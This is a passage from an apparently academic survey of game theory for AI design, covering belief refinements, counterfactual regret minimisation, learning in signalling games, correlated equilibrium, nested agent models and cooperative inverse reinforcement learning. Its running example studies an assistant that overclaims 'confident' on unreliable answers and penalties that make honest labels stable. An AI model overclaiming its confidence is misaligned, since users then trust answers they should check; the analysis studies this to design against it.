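1. A player takes an action with positive probability exactly when the action leads to a node as plausible as the one before it.
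2. The same holds for nature's moves.
3. A node in an information set gets positive belief exactly when no other node in that set is more plausible.

Konicki and colleagues reproduce a three-player game from Bonanno in which these requirements rule out a belief. In software terms, a coordinating agent is expected never to delegate a task, but if it did, a coding agent would run the tests before returning the work. A reviewer sees that the work was delegated but not whether the coding agent ran the tests. Even after unexpected delegation, the coding agent's strategy makes "delegated and tested" more plausible than "delegated and untested", so the reviewer must be certain that the coding agent ran the tests. Weak PBE would let the reviewer assume that it didn't and reject good work.

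Bonanno's ranking is easier to check by computer than a limit, but weaker. It allows the odd belief in the testing example, because an order may rank "lenient test, unreliable answer" above "lenient test, reliable answer". The three requirements don't force a surprising move to be equally plausible at two nodes that the player making it can't tell apart.

The rules compare as follows in the three examples, assuming a finite menu of tests:

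| Rule | Coding agent ran the tests, after surprise delegation | Answer is reliable, after a pass on the surprise test | Answer is reliable, after a surprise "confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak PBE | Any belief | Any belief | Any belief |
| Fudenberg and Tirole | Outside its class of games | Outside its class of games | Any belief |
| Bonanno | Certain | Any belief | Any belief |
| Plain consistency | Certain | 2/3 | Any belief |
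| Sequential equilibrium | Certain | 2/3 | Any belief |

The last column is the problem for the pooling equilibrium. All five rules restrict how a belief fits with other beliefs and strategies, but none restricts beliefs based on why an assistant would say "confident".

### Asking who could gain from the surprise

In-Koo Cho and David Kreps's *intuitive criterion*, from 1987, tests a signalling equilibrium in two steps. The first step finds, for each unused signal, the types of sender that would do worse by sending it than they do in equilibrium, even if the receiver gave the response they liked best among those that some belief could justify. These types are given probability zero after that signal. The second step checks whether any remaining type is sure to gain from sending the signal, given any belief the receiver could still hold. If so, the equilibrium fails.

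At k = 1.5, an assistant with an unreliable answer would get at most −0.5 by saying "confident", compared with 0 from pooling. The first step therefore rules out the unreliable type and leaves only the reliable one, so the user must set $p_C = 1$ and use the answer. The reliable assistant then gains by switching to "confident", which rules out the pooling equilibrium.

The result depends on the penalty k. An unreliable assistant can get at most 1 − k from saying "confident", which is below 0 only if k is above 1. At k = 0.5, both types could gain by saying it, so the criterion excludes neither, and the pooling equilibrium survives with $p_C = 0.5$.

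A stronger rule called D1 removes the pooling equilibrium there too. D1 compares the user responses that would make each type willing to use the "confident" label. If the user accepts a share $y_C$ of "confident" answers, a reliable assistant gains from the label whenever $y_C$ is above 0, while an unreliable one does at least as well as before only if $y_C$ is at least k. Since the reliable assistant gains in every case where the unreliable one would be willing to use the label, and also when $y_C$ is between 0 and k, D1 gives the unreliable type probability zero. Pooling therefore fails for every positive k, which leaves the mixed equilibrium for k below 1 and honest labels for k above 1.

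This is a much better result for the designer than the one in the previous section, where a penalty above 1 only made honest labels possible. But it depends on the intuitive criterion, which treats an unexpected "confident" label as a deliberate choice by an assistant that understands its payoffs. If the label instead comes from a software fault that affects reliable and unreliable answers equally, $p_C = 0.5$ is the right belief and the user should check.

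It also relies on the user knowing k. A user who thinks the penalty may be 0.5 can't conclude that only a reliable assistant would benefit from saying "confident". Publishing the penalty and showing that it is enforced might therefore encourage honest labelling as much as raising it would.

Game theorists have raised another objection, which matters in some games but not in this one. If the user expects reliable assistants to deviate from the equilibrium, "hedged" becomes evidence of an unreliable answer, so the equilibrium payoffs used in the first step may no longer be what an assistant gets by not deviating. Here those payoffs stay the same, because the user already checks every "hedged" answer and can't treat it any worse.

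### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Solving the labelling game by hand took a few lines of algebra. For large games, the standard method is *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. It plays the game against itself many times and shifts each player towards the actions that would have done better:

1. Start with a strategy that gives every action at an information set the same probability.
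2. Go through the whole tree. At each information set, compute what each action would have earned and subtract what the current strategy earned. The difference is the *regret* for not having taken that action.
3. Multiply the regret by the probability that nature and the other players would bring play to that point if the player to move were trying to get there. This is the "counterfactual" part. Add the result to a running total.
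4. In the next round, play each action in proportion to its total regret, ignoring negative totals. If three actions have totals of 3, 1 and −2, their new probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no total is positive, go back to equal probabilities.
5. After many rounds, return the average of all the strategies, giving a round more weight at an information set if the player's own strategy made that set likelier to be reached.

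In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, but it needn't approach a PBE. If both types of assistant always hedge, the probability of reaching the user's "confident" information set is zero. Step 3 then multiplies her regret there by zero, so CFR doesn't correct a bad response.

PBE-CFR, the algorithm that Konicki and colleagues propose for two-player games, changes CFR in two ways. First, it computes regret as if play had already reached the information set, weighting each node by the player's current belief instead of by the probability of getting there. It also drops the weights from the final average. Second, it recomputes the beliefs from the new strategies after every round. It uses Bayes' rule at information sets that play can reach. At information sets that play cannot reach, it builds a plausibility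 order from the strategies and spreads the belief evenly over the most plausible nodes.

The labelling game at k = 1.5 is small enough to follow by hand:

| Round | Share called "confident" (reliable, unreliable) | $p_C$, $p_H$ | Share used ("confident", "hedged") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2, 0 | 1, 1/3 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1/2, 0 | 1, 1/3 | 3/4, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

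In round 1 the labels carry no information. Using an answer is worth −0.5 to the user and checking is worth 0, so she starts checking everything. An unreliable assistant gets −1 from "confident" and 0.5 from "hedged", so it starts hedging. A reliable assistant gets 0.5 from either label and has no reason to change.

That leaves only reliable answers among those labelled "confident". In round 2, using one would earn the user 1, while her strategy of checking earns 0. Her total regret for using "confident" answers is now −0.25 + 1 = 0.75, and her total for checking them is 0.25, so in round 3 she uses three quarters of them. The reliable assistant now prefers the label "confident". By round 4 the players have reached the honest equilibrium, and they stay there.

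The run avoids the pooling equilibrium for much the same reason that the intuitive criterion rejects it. The penalty drives unreliable assistants away from "confident" first, so the user sees the label only on good answers and learns to trust it. This result depends on the uniform start, in which the assistant tries both labels.

Spreading belief evenly ignores probabilities that the player knows. After a pass on the surprise test, the user would have a belief of 1/2 instead of 2/3, and she would refuse an answer she should be willing to use. The pseudocode also mishandles ties. It admits a node to the most plausible group only if the node outranks another, so when all the nodes tie, the group is empty and every belief is zero. An implementation should follow the written description instead.

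The paper's main routine averages the strategies from every round, including the uniform first one, so each action keeps at least a small probability in the final answer. Every information set is therefore reachable, and Bayes' rule sets all the final beliefs. After 1,000 rounds of the labelling game, for example, the averaged assistant still calls 0.05% of unreliable answers "confident". These leftover probabilities act like Kreps and Wilson's mistakes, except that their relative sizes come from the history of the computation rather than from an analyst's choice.

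### What the tests of PBE-CFR show

Konicki and colleagues state a convergence theorem for two-player zero-sum games. After T rounds, the most that player j can gain by changing one action at an information set is at most

$$\frac{\Delta_j\,|A|}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the difference between j's highest and lowest payoffs and |A| is the number of actions there. With payoffs from −1 to 1 and two actions, getting this bound down to 0.01 takes 160,000 rounds.

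One step in the proof needs more support. The standard theory of regret bounds the average regret over all the rounds, but the theorem needs a bound on the regret of the averaged strategy, given the beliefs that go with that strategy. The proof's justification is that this follows by definition. It doesn't follow so directly, because payoffs depend on products of strategies and beliefs that both change from round to round, and the average of products is generally not the product of the averages. The theorem may well be true, but someone who needs the guarantee should run the three-step check on the final assessment.

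The theorem doesn't cover games with some common interest, which include most games between an assistant and its user. For these there are only experiments. The test games come from a variant of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes over several rounds. In this variant, neither player sees the chance event in each round, and payoffs are random and not zero-sum. The researchers solved about 1,200 games from a version with four actions and about 800 from a version with five. For each solution they recorded the largest gain available at any information set:

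| Rounds | Average largest gain, four-action version | Average largest gain, five-action version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

Payoffs in these games are around 10, so the errors are about a thousandth of the payoffs, which is good enough for many purposes. But the errors hardly shrink after the first 1,000 rounds. If they fell in proportion to 1/√T, as in the theorem, the five-action figure would drop from 0.0113 to about 0.0036 by round 5,000, but it only drops to 0.0096. Because these figures are averages, they could reflect a small error in every game or a large one in a few, so it remains open whether more computing would bring all of these games to an exact equilibrium.

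Running times were usually longer than CFR's but of the same order of magnitude. In theory, the time grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the number of nodes and the square of the largest number of actions. The square comes from building the plausibility order, which compares the actions at each node in pairs. A game tree with a separate branch for every sentence a language model could write is far too large for this, so a designer would have to solve a simplified model, such as the labelling game, which reduces answers to two labels.

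Konicki and colleagues also tested whether PBE helps to build such models. Their procedure solves a small game extracted from a simulator, uses reinforcement learning to find strategies that do well against the solution, adds them to the game and repeats. In a Goofspiel variant in which the second player can't see the first player's current move, solving for a PBE at each step mostly produced better models than solving for a Nash equilibrium. In a bargaining game, neither method was clearly better. The researchers suggest this is because the bargaining models contained few points at which a player was unsure where it was in the tree. The evidence for an advantage is weak because the Goofspiel comparison averaged only five trials.

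### Which equilibria learning reaches

An algorithm that computes an equilibrium can stop and recompute every belief. Agents in training usually just adjust their strategies, step by step, in whatever direction improves their payoffs. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, studied whether that is enough. They compared four methods in games with two types, two signals and two actions:

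- *Projected gradient ascent* moves each strategy in the direction of higher payoff and then adjusts the probabilities so that they are valid.
- *Mirror ascent* multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its payoff.
- *Optimistic mirror ascent* takes an extra step, on the guess that the next round's payoffs will resemble this round's.
- *PPO*, a reinforcement-learning method also used to train language models, learns from sampled plays and their rewards.

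Each method ran 50 times from starting points near an equilibrium and 50 times from random ones. A run succeeded if it ended within 0.01 of an equilibrium:

| Equilibria of the game | Gradient ascent | Mirror ascent | Optimistic mirror ascent | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One pooling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| One pooling and one separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
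| Two separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several pooling | 56%, 82% | 52%, 82% | 48%, 84% | 88%, 98% |
| One semi-separating (mixed) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Where a cell gives two figures separated by a comma, the first is for nearby starts and the second is for random ones.

Nearly all the successes are in games with *strict* equilibria, in which each player has exactly one best action at every information set. When a game had both a pooling and a separating equilibrium, the starting point determined which one the run reached, whichever method was used. Learning therefore doesn't reliably make the same selection as the intuitive criterion.

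In the game with a mixed equilibrium, the strategies from three of the methods kept changing for all 2,000 steps. Only the optimistic method converged, after a median of about 40 steps from nearby starts and 70 from random ones. With four types, four signals and four actions, it needed between 6,033 and 10,630 steps from nearby starts, and 18% of its runs from random starts did not converge within 12,000 steps.

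The labelling game has a mixed equilibrium when k is between 0 and 1. Sahitaj and colleagues did not test that game, but their results suggest that the overclaiming rate might never settle at 1/2 under ordinary training with a penalty of 0.5. Instead, the rate and the users' trust could keep changing in response to each other. A single measurement would then poorly predict behaviour a month later.

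For strict equilibria there is also a theorem. If every signal is in use, an equilibrium is strict exactly when it is *variationally stable*, which means roughly that from any nearby strategies, the directions of higher payoff point back towards it. Mirror ascent then converges from any start that is close enough. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that stability holds at least within a distance of

$$\frac{\delta}{2L},\qquad L=\max\left\{\bar u_S,\ \frac{2\,\bar u_R}{\min_\theta \pi(\theta)}\right\}$$

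Here δ is the smallest loss any player suffers by switching from its best action, and π(θ) is the prior probability of type θ. The terms $\bar u_S$ and $\bar u_R$ are the most that the sender's and receiver's payoffs can change when the receiver changes its action.

The honest equilibrium at k = 1.5 is strict, so the formula applies. The smallest loss, δ, is 0.5, which an unreliable assistant incurs by overclaiming. The receiver's action changes the assistant's payoff by at most 1 and the user's by at most 2, and each type has a prior probability of 1/2, so L = 8. The guaranteed distance is 0.5/16, or about 0.03. This distance counts each change in probability twice, once for the action and once for its alternative, so the errors in the four probabilities of the two strategies may add up to only about 0.016. At k = 1.1, δ is 0.1 and the guaranteed region is five times smaller. The experiments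 suggest that the true region is much larger, but when the penalty is just above 1, honest labels are proven stable only against very small errors.

No comparable guarantee covers all starting points in this game. Sahitaj and colleagues give one, about the average of play over time, for games in which each type prefers its honest signal whatever the receiver does. The labelling game doesn't meet that condition, because a reliable assistant would rather hedge and have its answer used than say "confident" and have it checked.

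The stability theorem doesn't apply to the pooling results, because a pooling equilibrium leaves a signal unused. When measuring the distance to a pooling equilibrium, the researchers also left out the receiver's response to the unused signal, so a success shows that play reached the right outcome but not that the off-path response was sensible. The code still had to assume some belief after an unused signal, and for the three gradient-based methods it used the prior. In the labelling game, that default would give $p_C = 1/2$ and support pooling on "hedged". Such a default sets an off-path belief, even though a programmer may add it only to avoid dividing by zero.

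### Programs that play games with hidden information

Some of the strongest game-playing programs work with explicit beliefs. ReBeL, a poker program published by Noam Brown and colleagues at Facebook in 2020, keeps a probability distribution over the cards each player might hold, which it calculates from the public actions and the strategies it assumes. It trains neural networks to value these distributions and searches ahead from the current one with a form of CFR. A Stratego program described by Samuel Sokota and colleagues in 2025 trains a network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces and searches over positions sampled from its predictions. These programs aim at a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, which guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement than a PBE. If the opponent makes a bet that no sensible player would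 make, a Nash strategy only has to respond well enough to keep the bet from being profitable, while a PBE requires the best response given a stated belief about the opponent's cards. Strong match results are therefore little evidence of how well a program plays after moves that its opponents never make. The guarantee also disappears outside zero-sum games. An assistant and a user who each play their part of a different Nash equilibrium, one with honest labels and one with pooling, can both do badly.

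## Deciding whether an equilibrium can tell a single agent what to do

An equilibrium includes a strategy for every player, but a designer usually builds only one of the players. The designer of the labelling assistant doesn't choose its users' strategies, and a firm that builds a purchasing agent doesn't design the other firms' agents it bargains with. An agent's equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be a best response only if the other players follow theirs.

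The difficulty appears in a game called the stag hunt. Two agents choose at the same moment, without communicating, whether to hunt stag or hare. An agent that chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too, and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses hare always gets 3. If an agent thinks the other will choose stag with probability p, it expects 4p from choosing stag, so stag is better only if p is above 3/4.

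Suppose agent A puts the probability that the other agent will choose stag at 0.8, and agent B puts it at 0.6. A expects 3.2 from stag and chooses it. B expects 2.4 from stag and chooses hare. Both are perfectly rational Bayesian agents, yet A gets 0 when hare would have given it 3, so the two choices are not a Nash equilibrium. In the equilibria without randomising, either both choose stag or both choose hare, so a designer who builds only A still has to decide which A should choose.

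### Is a prior over the other player enough?

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, took the view that probability is personal and applied it to games. *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998) summarises their argument. A player should maximise expected utility given its probabilities for what the others will do, but Bayesian rationality does not fix those probabilities. Whether the other players are rational, whether they think A is rational, and what they want are all empirical questions. A should use whatever evidence it has about how they behave, and if play then ends outside every equilibrium, that does not necessarily mean anyone made a mistake.

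Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this discards information. Players who are rational and expect each other to be rational are limited in what they can sensibly expect, and equilibrium concepts are meant for working out those limits.

This information is very useful in the footbridge game from the first section. Each of two neighbours gains 1 if somebody builds, and each has a private cost between 0 and 2. A rational neighbour never builds at a cost above 1, so the other builds at most half the time. A neighbour should therefore build whenever their own cost is below 1/2. If both reason this way, each builds at least a quarter of the time, so neither should build at a cost above 3/4. The next two steps raise the lower limit to 5/8 and lower the upper limit to 11/16. The limits converge to 2/3, which is the equilibrium cutoff. Someone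 designing only one of the neighbours could justify that cutoff without assuming that the other plays an equilibrium.

In the stag hunt, the same information doesn't help A choose. A can justify either stag or hare by expecting B to make the same choice, because B expects A to make it, and so on.

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general concept. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, put the definition in words. A strategy is justifiable if it is best for some belief about what the other player will do. It is *rationalizable* if that belief includes only justifiable strategies, which the other player can justify by beliefs of the same kind, and so on without end. Bernheim argues that rationality alone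 gives no reason to discard any rationalizable strategy. In the stag hunt, all four combinations of choices are rationalizable, including A choosing stag while B chooses hare.

So Harsanyi is right about the footbridge, and Kadane and Larkey are right about the stag hunt. A designer can run the elimination on their game to find out which case applies.

### Correlated equilibrium

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987), like Kadane and Larkey, starts with agents that hold probabilities about one another's choices. He argues that equilibrium still follows if the agents share a prior, but it is a *correlated equilibrium*, a looser concept than Nash equilibrium.

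One of his examples is the game of chicken. Picture two delivery robots that meet at a narrow door:

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A device picks one of the three outcomes without a collision, each with probability 1/3, and tells each robot only its own part. A robot told to wait thinks the other is equally likely to wait or go, so waiting is worth 4 and going is worth 3.5. A robot told to go knows that the other will wait, so going is worth 7 and waiting is worth 6. So both obey, and each averages 5. In the Nash equilibrium where both randomise independently, each averages about 4.67.

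In general, let p(a, b) be the probability that A does a and B does b. The distribution p is a correlated equilibrium if A can't gain by replacing any action a with another action a′,

$$\sum_b p(a,b)\,[u_A(a,b)-u_A(a',b)]\ \ge\ 0,$$

and the same holds for B.

Aumann's theorem doesn't need a device. It starts from a full description of every possible state of the world, including what each player does in it. Players have private information about the state, and each knows its own action. If they share a prior and every player maximises expected payoff in every state, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. This follows because whenever A does a, its information makes a at least as good as a′, and averaging over all those occasions gives the inequality above.

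It might seem that the theorem rules out the mismatch between A and B in the stag hunt. It doesn't, as this shared prior shows:

| A | B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 12/17 |
| Stag | Hare | 3/17 |
| Hare | Stag | 0 |
| Hare | Hare | 2/17 |

If each agent knows only its own choice, then when A chooses stag, it assigns a probability of 12/15, or 0.8, to B choosing stag. When B chooses hare, it assigns a probability of 3/5, or 0.6, to A choosing stag. Those are the beliefs we started with, and the remaining choices are also best responses. Two rational agents with the same prior can therefore end up with A choosing stag and B choosing hare 3 times in 17. The equilibrium is a property of the whole distribution, and A may still get 0 in a single play.

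The shared prior is the weak point. Aumann calls it the only part of his model that isn't a tautological consequence of the Bayesian approach. He defends it by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, points out that Aumann's claim depends on this controversial assumption. The assumption looks especially doubtful for artificial agents, because coherence doesn't determine a prior and two companies have no particular reason to choose the same one.

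Without a shared prior, an equilibrium gives a single agent very little guidance. Aumann gives a zero-sum game in which one player can guarantee itself a win of 1 and the other can prevent it from winning more. If their priors differ, both can rationally abandon those safe strategies, each expecting to win 3 from the other.

*Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) derives correlated equilibrium with a weaker assumption about priors. It extends the Dutch book argument from one agent to a group by requiring that an outsider who bets with all the players can't be sure of a profit. This is a natural standard for someone responsible for the whole group. But if A's bets are coherent on their own, it's less clear why A's designer should give anything up to protect the group.

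### What the agents would have to know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out how much players must know for their beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium. They call the probabilities a player assigns to the others' actions its *conjecture*, and they use "know" to mean "assign probability 1 to".

With two players, it is enough that each player knows the payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that both are rational. In the stag hunt, for example, if A knew B's payoffs, that B was rational, and that B's conjecture was 0.6, A would know that B was going to choose hare and could no longer think stag had a probability of 0.8. Their mismatch is possible only because some of this knowledge is missing.

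The theorem guarantees that the agents' conjectures form an equilibrium, but their actions may not form one. Suppose both conjectures are exactly 3/4 and each agent knows the other's. These conjectures form the game's mixed equilibrium, so each agent is indifferent between stag and hare. A may then choose stag while B chooses hare, and A gets 0 again.

If there are three or more players, they must also share a prior, and their conjectures must be *common knowledge*, meaning everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin each pick heads or tails. Rowena wins if the picks match, and Colin wins if they don't. Matt can bet on a match, which pays 3 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong, or decline and get 2. All three agree that Rowena and Colin each pick heads half the time. But Matt also thinks their picks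 match with probability 3/4, so he values the bet at 2.25 and takes it.

Everyone's conjecture is common knowledge here, and so is everyone's rationality. Yet the result isn't a Nash equilibrium, because that would require Rowena and Colin to pick independently, and the bet would then be worth only 1.5. Matt expects a correlation that Rowena and Colin don't, and a shared prior would have excluded the disagreement. (A third party that deals with two copies of one language model might well expect such a correlation.)

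These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since agents can happen to reach an equilibrium while knowing very little. But Aumann and Brandenburger's examples show that the result can fail if any condition is dropped or substantially weakened. To illustrate how one agent could know another's conjecture, they suggest a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about customers. The developer of an assistant could create similar knowledge by publishing the user behaviour it trained the assistant to expect.

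Aumann and Brandenburger stress that their framework describes what players do and believe, and doesn't suggest actions to them. An analyst can use the theorem to explain why A and B failed to coordinate, but A can't use it to choose between stag and hare.

### Modelling others to a finite depth

In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi approached the problem from a single agent's point of view. Their *interactive POMDP* extends the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting over time in a world it can't fully see. In their version, the agent assigns joint probabilities to physical states of the world and models of the other agents. A model can include what another agent believes, wants and can observe.

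Since those beliefs may concern the first agent, the definition needs a lowest level to keep the nesting from going on forever. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats what others do as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent can also have beliefs about level-1 agents, and so on. After each observation, the agent works out what the other agent would have done under each model it has of that agent. It gives more weight to the models that fit what it saw, and updates the beliefs in each model to account for what the other agent probably saw. It then plans the actions with the highest expected payoff.

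This gives A an action to take even if B never plays an equilibrium. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi present it as a complement to Nash equilibrium, but A has to maintain all those models, which takes a lot of computation. With M models at each level, planning at level l requires solving on the order of M^l single-agent problems, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels.

What the agent loses is any justification for the bottom level. The table follows three games upwards, assuming that each agent is certain the other is one level below it. At level 0, the stag hunter and the neighbour each treat the other's choice as a coin flip, while the boat buyer treats the surveyor's 30% pass rate for unsound boats as fixed:

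| Level | Stag hunt | Footbridge cutoff | Surveyor's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hare | 0.50 | Buyer trusts a pass |
| 1 | Hare | 0.75 | Surveyor passes every boat |
| 2 | Hare | 0.63 | Buyer stays at home |
| 3 | Hare | 0.69 | Surveyor fails unsound boats |
| 4 | Hare | 0.66 | Buyer trusts a pass |

In the footbridge game, a poor guess at level 0 stops affecting the agent's choice within a few levels. In the stag hunt, the level-0 guess affects every level. If the level-0 hunter had expected the noise to choose stag 80% of the time, every level would have chosen stag. In the surveyor's game, the choice cycles as the levels increase, so an agent's behaviour depends on the level at which the designer stopped.

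The agent also always assumes that others reason less deeply than it does. Two level-3 agents each model the other as level 2 or below, and both are wrong. More depth doesn't fix this, because a level-4 agent has no model of another level-4 agent. An agent needs a different kind of prior to account for others at its own level.

### Which equilibrium?

Suppose both designers build agents that play equilibrium strategies. A's designer picks the stag equilibrium because it has the higher payoff, and B's designer picks the hare equilibrium because it is safer. A then plays stag while B plays hare, so the agents again fail to coordinate.

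Harsanyi and Selten tried to settle such cases with general rules for selecting an equilibrium. Their payoff dominance criterion favours stag because both players get more. Their risk dominance criterion favours hare because a player loses 3 by wrongly choosing stag but only 1 by wrongly choosing hare. Their 1988 theory gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi later abandoned that priority, so a designer can hardly assume that every other designer has adopted it.

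In *Strategic behavior and counterfactuals*, Bicchieri (1988) attributes the problem to the players' beliefs. When there are several equilibria, more than one belief is rational, and no player can be certain which the others hold. She concludes that a theorist has to model how players form their beliefs. A designer would therefore have to specify what evidence A uses to predict B, which is close to what Kadane and Larkey wanted.

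Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, discussed the problem in an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI X-risk Research Podcast. Someone using game theory to predict people can say that any of several equilibria might occur, but someone building a learning agent has to choose a training scheme, which affects which equilibrium the agent reaches. People can also rely on conventions, such as which side of the road to use, while AI systems that meet for the first time may have none.

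Oesterheld adds that greater capability needn't help. If training mostly makes agents good at responding to their surroundings, two highly capable agents can settle on hunting hare and stay there, because that is each one's best response to the other. An assistant that hedges every answer and a user who checks every answer can get stuck in the same way.

### Ngo's objection to the ideal

The arguments so far assume that a good agent approximates a perfect Bayesian. The AI researcher Richard Ngo disputes this in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). He rejects the view that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality by which we should understand less capable agents too, though he does not object to Bayesian statistics.

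Ngo compares an ideal Bayesian to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which consists of one gigantic lookup table. A table with the best action for every input over the next million years would behave perfectly, but studying it would teach us nothing about thinking. An ideal Bayesian has to list every way the universe could be and calculate how each would develop. Ngo thinks this makes it a different kind of thing from a reasoner with limited computing power, and sees no reason to expect lessons about one to apply to the other.

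One reply is that strategic concepts such as costly signalling, social dilemmas and equilibrium selection seem indispensable, and that nobody can state them clearly without a model of beliefs and preferences. In the labelling game, for example, raising a small penalty changes the users' behaviour and not the assistant's, and it would be hard even to state this result without payoffs and the probability $p_C$. A sceptic can grant that the concepts are useful and still doubt that they need to be stated so precisely. Perhaps theorists use Bayesian models only because they have no better ones.

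Ngo's objection seems to apply more strongly to I-POMDPs and AIXI than to the labelling game. A person can do that game's calculations by hand, and the doubtful step is reducing a conversation to two labels. It would take a separate argument to show that a large AI system does, or should, reason by computing posteriors over everything that might happen.

### What a designer may claim

An equilibrium is a reasonable prediction when something leads the agents to it. In the footbridge game, a few steps of mutual reasoning are enough. In other games, the agents might know one another's conjectures or have had long enough to learn how the others behave, though learning doesn't always converge. The designer should say which of these applies and why it singles out one equilibrium. For a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the explanation also has to cover off-path responses.

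Someone who controls the whole system can use an equilibrium as a requirement. A firm that builds both stag hunters can program them to hunt stag and tell each what the other will do. The owner of the two robots can install the device at the door. A marketplace operator can't write the traders' strategies, but it can recommend some and use the three-step check to make sure that no trader would gain by ignoring the recommendation while the others follow it.

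A designer who sends a single agent among strangers can usually claim neither, but can still claim that the agent responds optimally to its stated beliefs, and can report what happens if those beliefs are wrong. For A, this means stating the probability it gives to B's choosing stag, the evidence for that probability and the threshold of 3/4. It also means stating that choosing stag earns 1 more than hare if B chooses stag too, and 3 less if B doesn't. A buyer would learn nothing from hearing that A "plays an equilibrium strategy", because both stag and hare qualify in this game.

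## Specifying an assistant that must learn what its user wants

In the labelling game, the assistant gains when users accept its answers, whether or not they are reliable, so the designer needs a penalty to support honest labels. The designer could instead give the assistant the same payoff as its user, but people can't write down everything they want. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell therefore proposes machines that pursue human objectives while being uncertain what those objectives are.

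An *assistance game* turns that proposal into a specification. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known version. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour, assuming that they act as if the machine weren't there. In the cooperative version, the human knows the machine is trying to learn and help, and can choose her actions accordingly.

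### The elements of the game

The written game contains:

- a set of states s, such as everything the players have built so far
- a set of actions for the human and another for the machine
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible values of θ, a parameter that describes what the human wants
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players receive
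- a prior over the first state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards

In Harsanyi's terms, θ is the human's type, which only she sees, and the machine has no private information. At each step both players see the state and each other's actions. A pair of strategies, one for the human and one for the machine, is worth

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

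The human has reason to teach and the machine has reason to learn, even though the definition doesn't require either, because a machine that knows more about θ can earn more of the reward they share. The machine doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should make her coffee, but it doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

### Turning two planners into one

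Planning for several agents with different information is extremely hard in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make it easier by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each value of θ. The coordinator then learns something about θ from the human's action.

The coordinator is a single agent acting in a world it can't fully see, so the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the state of the world together with θ. There is always a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state, the machine's posterior over θ and, for the human, θ itself. The machine doesn't need to remember anything else about the past.

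The remaining computational difficulty comes from the number of rules the human could follow. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a human and a robot cook together, and only the human knows the recipe. At each step, they each prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. A rule for the human picks one of these four actions for each possible recipe, so two recipes give 4² = 16 rules. The coordinator chooses a rule for the human and an action for the robot, which gives it 16 × 4 = 64 options. With ten recipes, it has about 4.2 million.

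Malik and colleagues remove the human's rules from the search. Planning works backwards from the end of the game, so by the time the planner evaluates a step, it already has the machine's planned response to each human action. The human knows θ, so the planner can calculate her best action directly:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max_{a^H}\sum_{s'}T(s,a^H,a^R,s')\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

Here s includes θ, T gives the probability of the next state s′, and σ is a plan in which the robot takes action aᴿ now and follows the plan v(aᴴ) after the human does aᴴ. The value of that plan in state s is α. The planner now searches only the robot's four actions at each step, however many recipes there are. Malik and colleagues report that this made exact methods faster by several orders of magnitude, although the robot still has to plan for every posterior it might reach.

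The same change allows for human error, because the planner can replace the maximum with an average over the actions a fallible person might take. A common choice makes each action's probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to her and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

### Paperclips and staples

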